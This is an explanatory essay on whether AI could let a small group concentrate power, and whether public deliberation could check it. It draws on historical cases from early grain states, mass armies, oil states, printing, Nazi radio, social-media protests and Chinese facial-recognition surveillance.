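# Whether AI could concentrate decision-making power, and whether public deliberation could prevent it

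## Power, public will and the claim about AI

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people can decide matters that affect everyone. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate power on an unprecedented scale. Institutions such as governments, armies and companies have needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes, fight and follow orders, which has given those people some influence over them. If AI systems could do the work instead, these institutions might no longer have to consider what the people under them want. One proposed safeguard is deliberation, informed discussion in which people weigh reasons before they judge. Its supporters hope that institutions which regularly ask the public for considered judgments, and act on them, will stay answerable even when machines do most of the work. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and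 colleagues, 2023) proposed building this kind of consultation into powerful institutions and into AI systems themselves.

A person can accept one half of this claim and reject the other. Someone who expects AI to free rulers from depending on their subjects may well doubt that such a ruler would listen to a panel of citizens. Others may think the danger is exaggerated but still want more deliberation because it leads to better decisions.

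### What power is, and when its concentration is extreme

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance that one person in a social relationship can carry out their own will even when others resist, whatever the basis for that chance. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (July 2026), Stead and Hobbs adapted this for the debate about AI, defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. The actor may be a person, a company or a state, and the means may be money, force, law or control over what people know. A company that gets its way because nobody objects also has power under this definition.

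Weber's stress on resistance can hide how much power depends on help. A general who puts down a protest needs the assistance of soldiers, drivers and cooks. The philosophical paper *The Grammar of Social Power* defines an agent's social power as the capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some people, despite the resistance of others. This definition captures the worry about AI better than Weber's does, because AI could supply the help that the general now needs from soldiers, who can refuse, without making the protesters any weaker.

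Stead and Hobbs reserve the phrase "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, which they then use to severely disempower most people. The definition also requires that the arrangement become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

An actor could acquire the power slowly, as when one AI developer builds a lead over years, or quickly, if its systems begin to improve their own successors. A hacker or an official with the right legal powers could also seize control of systems that someone else built. Exclusive access is not necessary, because a government might use the same models as everyone else and still gain far more from them by combining them with a police force.

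An advantage of this kind is not yet disempowerment. A company that has the best model in the world, but sells it in a competitive market under laws it cannot rewrite, meets only the first condition. For Stead and Hobbs, disempowerment includes mass surveillance of political opponents, the loss of most people's income from work, military domination, and control over the information from which people form their beliefs. Their threshold is global, so a coup in one small country would not meet it, however terrible for the people living there. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours sets a slightly different threshold in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration*: a small number of people making all of the important decisions about the future.

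Entrenchment, the last part of the definition, means that nobody can remove or overrule the holders of power by ordinary means. Past rulers have lost office because their generals or ministers turned on them, a foreign rival beat them, or they died. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could weaken each of these checks: loyal software could replace the ministers, a growing technical lead could hold off rivals, and a ruler's values, once built into AI systems, could outlast the ruler. Entrenchment is the most important part of the definition and the hardest to establish in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, points out that concentration alone does not show that anyone will lose power permanently. Anyone who predicts permanence has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

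### How people hold institutions to their wishes

Those means of correction fall into three broad groups: formal rules, the withdrawal of cooperation, and public argument.

Formal rules include elections, courts, and a legislature's powers over a government. The checks that operate between elections can weaken even when elections do not. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) rated countries on many separate aspects of democracy for the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg. Their measure of how far the legislature constrains the president in the United States fell by a third in 2025, while their measures of elections there held steady. They attribute the wider decline to a rapid concentration of powers in the presidency, so formal rules can evidently weaken without AI being the main cause.

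Voting works largely as a threat, since a government that strays too far from what voters want loses office. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes this as one side of a contest. Governments can also restrict the people, for instance by limiting free speech, and AI may help whichever side has more of it. 80,000 Hours adds that if AI makes events move very fast, an election every four or five years may come after the decisions that matter.

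People can also withdraw their cooperation. Workers strike, taxpayers refuse to pay, soldiers mutiny, and people or firms leave. These actions have force because rulers depend on other people's work, taxes, military service and obedience. A strike at a power station is effective because it stops the station, but if machines ran the station, it would keep producing electricity after the workers walked out. AI threatens this form of resistance more directly than any other, and 80,000 Hours concludes that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective once machines did all economic and military work.

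"All" is a demanding condition, though. If AI falls short of it, the effect could be the opposite for some workers. 80,000 Hours says that the tasks only humans can do might become the bottleneck of the whole economy, and so become very valuable, at least for a while. A half-automated army might need fewer people but depend more on each of them.

Public argument, meaning journalism, protest, petitions and ordinary persuasion, changes what officials can defend in public and lets people discover that others share their complaint. 80,000 Hours describes several ways AI could damage it. Companies and governments might develop their strongest systems in secret. Change might come too fast for anyone without those systems to follow. People might rely on AI advisers whose advice favours the companies that built them, and lobbyists might use AI to persuade each legislator individually. 80,000 Hours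 calls the threat to public argument the least studied of the dangers it covers, and concedes that human defences against persuasion may already be quite good. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes much further, claiming that AI already outcompetes democratic deliberation through the speed and scale at which it processes and spreads information. The works it cites in support date from 2013 and 2019, before chatbots were widely used, so they are weak evidence about present systems.

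Researchers expect AI to weaken all three, but the experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route to concentrated power matters most. There is a good case for putting lost cooperation first, because formal rules and public argument both depend partly on the chance that people will refuse to work for someone who breaks the rules. A court order has an effect only if officials carry it out, and an election removes a government only if the police and the army accept the result. Similarly, a minister who needs nobody's help can put up with a great deal of criticism.

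AI could also work against the concentration of power. 80,000 Hours mentions that it might make government more transparent, give ordinary consumers very capable advisers, and make more direct forms of democracy practical by making it easier to combine many people's preferences.

### Public will, and three ways of asking about it

Public will is what the people affected by a decision want after they have had a chance to consider it. Consideration matters because first reactions often rest on mistakes. Konya and colleagues give the example of a person who opposes a tax law because they believe it will raise their taxes, when it would actually lower them. If they knew this, they might support the law. Konya and colleagues take a person's will to be a final, considered judgment about which future to prefer, following the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who treated the will as the last appetite or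 aversion before an act.

"The people affected" can mean the residents of one street or all of humanity, depending on the decision. They will rarely all want the same thing, so public will is seldom a single answer. Konya and colleagues accept that individual wills conflict and that some procedure must turn them into one decision, but they leave open which procedure is right.

A town might have to decide whether to let a company build a data centre, a large building full of computers of the kind that train and run AI. This is a current issue in American politics, and Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that the push for a moratorium on data centres was going mainstream in the Democratic Party. The town could put the question to its residents in at least three ways.

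A research firm conducting a poll might phone a few hundred residents and ask whether they support or oppose the project. The result, which the council can ignore, estimates current opinion in the town, including the guesses of people who first heard of the project during the call.

Every registered voter may take part in a vote, and the law can make the result binding. Each vote counts equally, whether or not the voter has read the planning documents. Voters choose between options set in advance, usually yes or no.

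For a deliberation, the council might choose forty residents by lottery, so that they roughly resemble the town, and invite them to meet over several weekends. They would question the company, the electricity supplier, a water engineer and the neighbours who object, then argue among themselves and make a recommendation. They might recommend approval on condition that the company pays for the new power lines and limits its water use, which was not an option in the poll or the ballot.

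The three could easily give different results. Suppose many residents oppose the project because they expect their electricity bills to rise. If the contract makes the company bear the cost, some of them will change their minds during the weekends. If it turns out that bills will rise, some supporters will change theirs. Other residents object to the noise or do not want the project there, and facts about bills will not change their minds. Konya and colleagues make the same distinction between what people want for its own sake and what they want as a means to something else. Wants of the second kind depend on beliefs that may be false.

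When forty people from a town deliberate, the thousands who stay at home learn nothing and agree to nothing. The group's recommendation usually doesn't bind anyone either. Konya and colleagues hold that people reveal their will through voluntary acts whose effect on the future everyone understands. They count elections as a clear case, because a constitution sets out what a vote does. Polls do poorly by that test because respondents don't know what their answers will change. So does a deliberation whose report the council may ignore. A deliberation gains force if the law gives it some, or if the council has reason to fear that ignoring it could lead to a strike, a lawsuit or a lost election.

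### How power is distributed today

80,000 Hours gives figures for how unequal power already is. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men together own about $1 trillion. Nearly six billion people live without free and fair elections.

The wealth figure has become outdated fastest. On 12 November 2026, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Larry Page had about $1.5 trillion between them, according to Bloomberg estimates in International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026). Musk had $891 billion of that, but Bloomberg put his wealth at $813 billion thirteen days later, so these fortunes depend largely on share prices. Meanwhile, the World Bank estimates that the number of very poor people fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026.

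Nord and colleagues count 6 billion people, 74% of the world's population, as living in autocracies at the end of 2025, compared with 50% in 2005. Only 7% live in liberal democracies, which combine free elections with effective courts and legislatures. The autocracy total depends heavily on their classification of India, home to more than 1.4 billion people, as an autocracy.

Other figures show that power is still widely spread. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and income inequality across the world is falling. 80,000 Hours also states that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP (the value of everything the world produces in a year) and that no company earns as much as 1%. The figure for countries is now slightly out of date, since Gallup's *The Coming $100 Trillion* gives the United States roughly 26%. The figure for companies compares Walmart's revenue of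 $680 billion with a world GDP of $110 trillion, which comes to about 0.6%. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of goods that other firms made, and GDP counts those only once. Money and votes are rough measures of the ability to secure outcomes, but the richest country and the largest company both still have to deal with others who hold most of the world's resources.

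Control over AI is far more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. As of December 2026, the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but people still staff the armies, tax offices, courts and power stations.

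## How grain, railways and oil changed whom governments depended on

Rulers have always depended on other people, and technology has helped determine which people and how many. A king funded by grain taxes needs farmers, while a government funded by oil may need only the workers who pump and ship it. In four historical cases this dependence grew, shrank or shifted to different people, and scholars still disagree about the political effects of each.

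### Grain and the first states

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue in *The Origin of the State* that the first states depended more on the kind of crop farmers grew than on the size of the food surplus, which is the traditional explanation and goes back to Adam Smith. Rulers, officials and soldiers had to be fed from what farmers grew, and some crops are easier to tax than others. Wheat and barley ripen in one season, so farmers have to store them for the rest of the year. A tax collector can find the store, take a share and carry it to people far away. Farmers can dig up cassava, a starchy root, at any time of year, and it rots soon after harvest, so there is rarely much to take.

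On this view, taxation came first and created the surplus. In early societies, extra food usually led to a larger population, which left nothing to spare. If an elite starts taking grain, the population shrinks, and each remaining farmer has more land and produces more. Eventually the farmers grow more than they eat, and the elite takes the difference. In Mayshar and colleagues' model, even a purely selfish ruler leaves farmers better off than bandits would, because the ruler can commit to taking a smaller share.

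To test the theory, Mayshar and colleagues used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies that grades political organisation on five levels, from independent communities to large states. Since a strong ruler might force people to grow grain, they predicted each society's crop from how many more calories cereals would yield than roots in the local climate, rather than relying only on what it actually grew. Growing mainly cereals raised a society by slightly more than one level, for instance from a tribe to a small chiefdom. Fertile land made no difference once they allowed for the crop.

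The exchange of crops across the Atlantic after 1500 provided a second test. Maize, potatoes and cassava reached Europe, Africa and Asia, which changed the best crop to grow in many places. Across 151 present-day countries, political hierarchy increased where the exchange had raised the advantage of cereals over roots, but not where it had only made the land more productive. European colonisation happened at the same time, but leaving out the periods in which countries were colonies shrank the effect by only about a third. The researchers also divided the map into squares and looked for ancient cities. They found cities in 21% of the squares where wild relatives of cereals grew but those of root crops did not, compared with 1.3% elsewhere.

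The first of these tests is weaker than it looks. In a replication also titled *The Origin of the State*, Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main results from the Ethnographic Atlas, then varied some of the choices in the analysis. When they capped the most extreme 3% of values for the cereal advantage, the estimated effect fell by half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Among societies that farmed at all, those that relied more on farming had more hierarchy, whichever crop they grew. Cook and colleagues did not re-examine the Atlantic exchange or the ancient cities, so their results don't affect that evidence.

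Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages to estimate whether grain or the state tended to come first. Grain most likely came first, while intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. States also gave up crops other than grain at about nine times the rate of other societies, as one would expect if rulers preferred crops they could tax. But 14 of the 90 states in the sample lived mainly on other foods, usually roots, and most of these states were in tropical Africa. The study had tax data for only 83 societies.

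Grain could also have supported a state that people wanted. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2022) studies southern Iraq, where a river suddenly changed course around 2850 BCE. The farmers it left behind needed canals, which several communities had to dig together. If rulers formed states to seize crops, they should have avoided the dried-out land, where there was little left to seize. Instead, the chance that a patch of this land belonged to a state rose by 13 percentage points, from an average of 6%. Records of tribute in the nearest city became twice as likely. The early kings had no enforceable authority over individuals and relied on the heads of extended families to organise the work.

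Mesopotamian farmers grew wheat and barley, so the Iraqi evidence cannot show whether a state could have supported itself on root crops, but it does show that people sometimes had their own reasons to form a government. The most plausible reading of this work is that grain made states easier to sustain, whatever first led people to accept them. A ruler still needed farmers to work, but once the harvest was stored, he could take a share of it with much less of their consent.

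### Railways, mass armies and the vote

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, armies largely ate what they found on the way. Napoleon's armies were known for their speed partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Railways removed this limit on army size, according to *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012). Trains could bring men, food and ammunition to the front, and commanders could direct them by telegraph. For the first time, governments could field armies of millions, in some cases as much as 10% of the population.

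Many political scientists had believed that the French Revolution made it possible to call up a whole people by inventing the idea of the "nation in arms". Onorato and colleagues collected army sizes for 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and looked for changes after three dates: 1789, when the revolution began; 1859, when France used railways in its Italian campaign; and 1970, a turning point in the development of cruise missiles. Armies grew sharply after 1859 and shrank after 1970, both in absolute numbers and as a share of the population. After 1789 there was no clear change across the great powers as a group, and even in France the increase was smaller than historians often suppose.

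Onorato and colleagues then added the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles to their analysis. Countries with more railway mobilised more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. Together, these accounted for much of the change in mobilisation after 1859 and after 1970. Governments that wanted huge armies might have built railways for that purpose, but Onorato and colleagues argue that governments expecting a war tended to nationalise railways or influence their routes, and only rarely built more. They offer no similar argument for cruise missiles, and they accept that nuclear weapons also helped to end the era of mass armies. Nationalism may have mattered too, by making men willing to fight once trains could carry them.

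Soviet military thinking gives some support to the part of the argument about missiles. An earlier draft by Onorato and colleagues describes how Soviet planners came to fear American precision weapons in the late 1970s. Their war plan depended on pushing a mass army quickly west across Europe, and weapons that could hit that army accurately from far away might have made the plan useless.

A government that needs millions of soldiers depends on almost every family, and those families may ask for something in return. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and abolished the property requirement for male voters in 1918. David Lloyd George, prime minister in 1918, later said that conscription had made the country see the injustice of sending men to risk their lives for a policy they had no say in. The 1918 reform also gave the vote to many women over 30, largely because of their war work.

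The pattern holds more widely, but only in wartime. Since the early nineteenth century, countries that had conscription and were at war had an estimated chance of about 12% each year of extending the vote to more men. The chance was 2.3% with conscription in peacetime and about 1.5% without conscription, whether or not the country was at war. These estimates are based on fewer than fifty extensions. Conscription had no detectable effect on other steps towards democracy, such as making governments answer to parliaments. It also did not protect democracies from coups; in Chile in 1973, for example, conscripts helped carry one out.

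Taxes followed a similar course. The top rate of federal income tax in the United States rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, two of the researchers who studied mass armies, argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries taxed the rich heavily when mass mobilisation made this seem fair, on the reasoning that a state that conscripted poor men's labour should also conscript rich men's wealth. Countries that fought the First World War with mass armies raised their top rates much further than countries that stayed out of it, but wars are also expensive, so it is hard to separate fairness from need.

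### Oil and the need for taxes

Governments need taxes from their people as well as soldiers. A government that collects income tax must persuade or force millions of people to report what they earn. Oil comes from a few fields and leaves through a few ports, and foreign customers pay for it. If a ruler can fund the government with that money, ordinary taxpayers lose a way to pressure it.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences, and the pattern was not limited to the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products did not. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations: governments could use oil money to keep taxes low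 and hand out favours, they could use it to strengthen their security forces, and growth based on oil did not bring the social changes, such as more education and more specialised jobs, that tend to make people demand a say in government.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons between countries may confuse the effect of oil with other differences, such as those between Saudi Arabia and Denmark. A state may also rely on oil because it is too weak to collect other taxes, in which case weak government leads to oil dependence rather than the reverse. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over long periods, with some data reaching back to 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as its government came to depend more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect over the long run and, if anything, greater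 dependence was associated with slightly more democracy.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this long view combined two periods that should be separated. Until the 1970s, foreign companies ran most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the fields and collected far more of the money, just as prices soared. When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to differ between the two periods, they found that it had made transitions to democracy less likely in the later one.

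Their reply fits the idea of dependence well, because oil does nothing for a ruler until the ruler receives the money from it. But the nationalisations came in a single wave, while much else in world politics was changing, so researchers cannot check the explanation against many independent cases. Haber and Menaldo did establish that oil has no fixed political effect. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it remained one.

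### Railway companies in the Gilded Age

In the United States, railways also gave private companies power over the government. The companies needed politicians to grant them charters, loans and the right to take land, and Congress gave them about 130 million acres. In the late 1860s Oakes Ames, a congressman, sold other members of Congress cheap shares in Crédit Mobilier, which was making large profits from building the Union Pacific railway. After a newspaper exposed the sales in 1872, the House of Representatives censured Ames and one colleague but expelled nobody.

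Much of the influence was more routine than this. Companies gave free passes to legislators, judges and newspaper editors. State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, so a railway with allies in one could help to pick a senator. The companies also had power over ordinary people that did not depend on politics. A farmer with only one line nearby had to pay whatever it charged. In *AI's railroad to corruption* (*Prospect*, November 2026), Zuckerman points out that the choice of a route could make land valuable or worthless, and describes how alliances of businessmen known as trusts kept prices high, often by bribing politicians to look away.

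The railways competed with one another for influence in Congress rather than controlling it as a bloc. *Railroaded* (2011), by the historian Richard White, shows that the great western lines were often badly run and spent much of their effort fighting each other. During the 1870s Collis Huntington of the Central Pacific lobbied hard to stop a rival, Thomas Scott, from getting federal support for a southern route. In letters about this fight, which came out in a lawsuit, Huntington discussed what it would cost to influence Congress. Having two rich companies compete for a vote put a legislator in a fairly strong position, though the public gained little from it.

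Reform took decades. Congress created a commission to regulate railways in 1887, but the companies challenged its decisions in court and won 15 of the 16 cases that reached the Supreme Court by 1905. A 1906 law let the commission set maximum rates and restricted free passes, and in 1907 Congress banned companies from contributing to federal election campaigns. In 1911 California, where the Southern Pacific had dominated politics, began letting citizens propose and vote on laws themselves. Voters gained the right to elect senators directly in 1913. Zuckerman also credits the secret ballot and the investigative journalists known as muckrakers.

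Historians disagree about whether the reformers or the railway companies won. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railway leaders wanted federal regulation because it protected them from price wars and from harsher state laws. If Kolko is right, the reforms of 1887 and 1906 were partly a product of the companies' influence. His argument applies much less to the direct election of senators or the California reforms, which changed who could make the rules. Later, cars and lorries gave passengers and shippers an alternative to the railways, which weakened the companies in a way that no law had.

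Zuckerman thinks the AI industry will probably repeat this pattern, since only the richest companies can afford to train the strongest models. American railway building took 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts that data centres will take 3.63% a year between 2025 and 2032, or $10.3 trillion in all. Heavy spending alone does not give an industry political influence, but the railways also controlled a service that farmers and towns could not replace.

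### What the cases share, and where the pattern fails

In all four cases, people's influence depended on whether they could withhold something that somebody powerful needed. Conscripts had their lives to offer, and railway companies had money and controlled the only route to market. Grain and oil reduced people's influence because rulers could raise revenue from them without much help from those who might refuse it.

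Rulers also depended on people for information. *Origins of Early Democracy* (Ahmed and Stasavage, 2020) found that early rulers were more likely to govern with councils where they had trouble judging how much farmers could produce. A bureaucracy that could measure the harvest was an alternative to a council. China is the standard example. Its rulers depended on their subjects' work but could get it without their consent. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, summarises Stasavage's later argument that they did this by using a central bureaucracy to monitor production, raise taxes and conscript soldiers.

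A government can therefore need its people without giving them a say in how it rules. The Soviet Union conscripted millions of men in the Second World War and gave them no free elections afterwards. To get something in return, people must be able to refuse as a group, and a government with enough police and informers can prevent that.

Rights can also outlast the need that produced them. Most great powers have far smaller armies than they had in 1945, but none of the democracies among them took the vote away from men when it stopped needing them as soldiers. High taxes on the rich were easier to reverse. The top American income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, and Scheve and Stasavage connect the general decline in top rates with the end of mass mobilisation. The right to vote may have lasted better because people can vote to keep it. Norwegians could already do this when the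 oil money arrived.

The rulers in these cases all still depended on other people. In 1978 the Shah of Iran had one of the largest oil incomes in the world, but that year oil workers went on strike and stopped most of the exports. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the government the Shah had left behind fell the same day. Because of oil, he had not depended on most taxpayers, but he still needed oil workers and soldiers, whose work AI might one day do.

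## How print, radio, the internet and surveillance changed who could speak and who could watch

Soldiers or oil workers can put pressure on a ruler only if many of them refuse to cooperate at the same time, and they have to communicate to arrange that. Cheaper communication makes this easier, but it also helps rulers persuade people and find out who is complaining. The two effects usually occur together, so economists have tried to separate them by comparing places that a technology reached early with places it reached late.

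### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, 60 of the 100 largest cities in Europe had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books. Cheaper paper and new inks helped cut the price of a book by around 85%. The Catholic Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers, ordering prayer books, papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Then Martin Luther began attacking the Church's teaching and abuses, and between 1517 and 1520 his 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies.

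Historians have long disagreed about whether the Protestant Reformation needed the printing press. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. The effect fell to 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600, as politics came to matter more and presses spread to other cities. Cities with presses may also have been larger and more literate than others, and might have become Protestant anyway, so the paper based its estimate on each city's distance from Mainz. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to have a press early, but distance from Mainz should not have affected a city's religion in any other way.

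A weakness of this method is that cities near Mainz were also mostly German-speaking, and many governed themselves, so the result depends on how well Rubin allowed for such differences. *A time to print, a time to reform*, by Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, used mechanical clocks instead. Towns with a clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, and this analysis also suggests that the press helped Protestantism spread.

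What the printers produced also mattered. Dittmar and Seabold found in *New media and competition* that cities whose printers published more Protestant works were more likely to reform their institutions, while books that taught business skills went with faster city growth. Competition between printers helped to predict what they published. Some of the evidence comes from printers' deaths, which changed competition in a city for reasons largely unrelated to its religion or trade. A bishop could presumably pressure a town's only printer more easily than several rivals.

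80,000 Hours writes that printing shifted power from the Church towards city merchants. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015) describes popular, largely middle-class movements that challenged city councils without help from princes. But in many other cities, according to Rubin, councils or princes welcomed the reformers because the reformers strengthened their position against the Church. The peasants who rose across much of Germany between 1524 and 1526 also printed their demands, but Luther rejected their grievances and the princes' armies crushed the revolt. The Church lost its near-monopoly on religious teaching, but the people who gained most already had some money, political office or soldiers.

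### Radio in Germany

Many rival printers could work in the same city, but Germany had only nine regional broadcasting companies, which the state postal company set up with private investors in 1923 and 1924. Until 1929 they mostly broadcast non-political programmes such as music and lectures. The government then added political news that favoured its own side and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he took control of the radio and used it to broadcast Nazi propaganda.

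In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used these two changes to measure the effect of what people heard. They calculated signal strength in each of 958 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the shape of the land. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with good and poor reception over five parliamentary elections between 1928 and 1933.

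While the Weimar government controlled the news, radio held the Nazis back. They won 18.2% of the vote in September 1930, and Adena and colleagues estimate that they would have won 22.3% without radio. The effect reversed within weeks of Hitler's appointment as chancellor. Hitler had never spoken on the radio before, but he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March 1933 election. The Nazis won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. The difference is about a quarter of their gain since the previous November's election.

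These effects are modest. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor after negotiations among politicians, a few months after the Nazis had lost votes, and not because of radio. By the March election, the Nazis had arrested Communist leaders and attacked their opponents' meetings. Comparing districts should remove most of the effect of this violence, unless the violence was worse where reception was good.

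Propaganda also worked better on some listeners than on others. In places with a long history of antisemitism, such as those where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death, exposure to Nazi radio led to more deportations of Jews, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. Exposure led to fewer deportations in places that had a sizeable Jewish community but no such history.

The government before Hitler's had made it easier for him to control radio. In the second half of 1932 it put the regional broadcasting companies under the interior ministry and ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour". The Nazis took over this system as soon as they came to office, although it had kept them off the air for most of three years.

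### Social networks and mobile phones

Radio listeners could not reply, or use the radio to find out whether their neighbours agreed with them. Social networks made both possible. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines VK, Russia's dominant social network, during the December 2011 protests against electoral fraud. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mainly his fellow students. They attracted friends and relatives at home, so VK spread faster in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university while Durov was there. The number of students a city sent a few years earlier or later had no such effect, which makes it less likely that these cities were simply richer or more political.

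On the first weekend after the election, protests took place in 133 of the 625 cities in the study. In a city with 10% more VK users, a protest was 4.6 percentage points more likely and the number of protesters was 19% higher. Support for the government was also higher where more people used VK, and in a survey a few weeks earlier, fewer people there had said they were ready to protest. Splitting users between VK and Facebook reduced protest in larger cities, although people discussed the fraud on both networks. Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK mainly made it easier for people who were already unhappy to act together, rather than turning people against the government.

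The protests did not stop Vladimir Putin from returning to the presidency in 2012. Durov left Russia in 2014, saying he had refused to give the security service data about Ukrainian protest groups. Companies with close ties to the state later took control of VK. As with German radio, the new owners took over the existing users and equipment.

In Africa, mobile phones helped people to protest only when they had a strong reason to. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2019) tracked phone coverage and protests from 1998 to 2012 in squares about 55 kilometres wide across the continent. Richer or more restless areas might have got phones sooner, so the study used differences in lightning, which damages phone equipment and slowed the spread of networks, to estimate the effect of coverage. When a country's growth fell by four percentage points, protests per person increased by 8% to 23%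 more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none.

Mobile phone coverage had no effect on protest in good economic years, and because most African economies grew steadily in this period, it had no effect on average. In bad years it increased protest, especially in countries that were not democracies and in those where the state had captured the traditional media. Surveys suggest that phones helped people learn how bad conditions were and made them more responsive to what others were doing. But Manacorda and Tesei note the sceptics' point that governments often control the physical networks and the rules they operate under, and can use the networks for surveillance and propaganda.

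### Facial recognition in China

To prevent a protest, the police need to know who is likely to organise it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps police in China prevent protests. They combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between police or other security bodies and facial-recognition companies.

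When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), local security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to show that the technology worked, because agencies buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore checked whether weather that makes protests more likely had less effect in places that had already bought more facial recognition. A stock one standard deviation larger reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. Facial recognition and cameras together reduced it by more than half, but cameras alone did not have this effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not have it either, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect modern or well-run local government.

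The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in half of the versions Beraja and colleagues ran, it was only marginally distinguishable from zero. Purchases, unlike weather, are not close to random, so something else about the places that bought more could explain part of the result. The researchers also warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

They also found that a year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. This smaller finding is more relevant to rulers' dependence on other people. Printing and radio had changed what rulers and subjects could say to each other, but facial recognition was replacing some of the people who enforced a ruler's orders.

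A conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, supports the distinction between watching people and identifying them. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more capacity for facial recognition had fewer protests, particularly where cameras were dense, but this correlation does not establish whether facial recognition was the cause. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 metres of the most heavily watched places, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

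Fewer protests could mean that the police stopped the organisers or that people no longer dared to take part. In either case, people may be as unhappy with the government as before. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models the second case. In the model, people weigh their wish to dissent, their boldness and the risk of punishment, and may keep quiet without anyone having to arrest them.

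Chinese surveillance has since become more connected, but it still has limits. DW describes a police system in the city of Zhangjiakou that records which train seat a person arrived in and adds photographs from face-scanning gates at ski resorts. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* reports that a series of violent attacks exposed gaps in the national system and led to a 2024 order to improve it. Barnes (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* that a Chinese company had struggled to develop predictive surveillance while American restrictions were in place.

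Police demand also helped build the industry. Within two years of a first contract from an area with recent unrest, a company produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and such companies became three times as likely to start exporting. A later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and these purchases coincided with a wider decline in their political institutions. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no decline in their electoral institutions.

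### How far the past can guide predictions about AI

The contrast between mature democracies and other buyers fits a broader argument that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make in *Power and Progress* (2023). They contend that a technology's effects depend on who decides how to use it and whether others are strong enough to demand a share. In medieval England, for example, lords and abbeys owned many mills and kept much of what the new machines produced. British factory workers waited decades for large wage gains, which came as they won the right to organise and vote.

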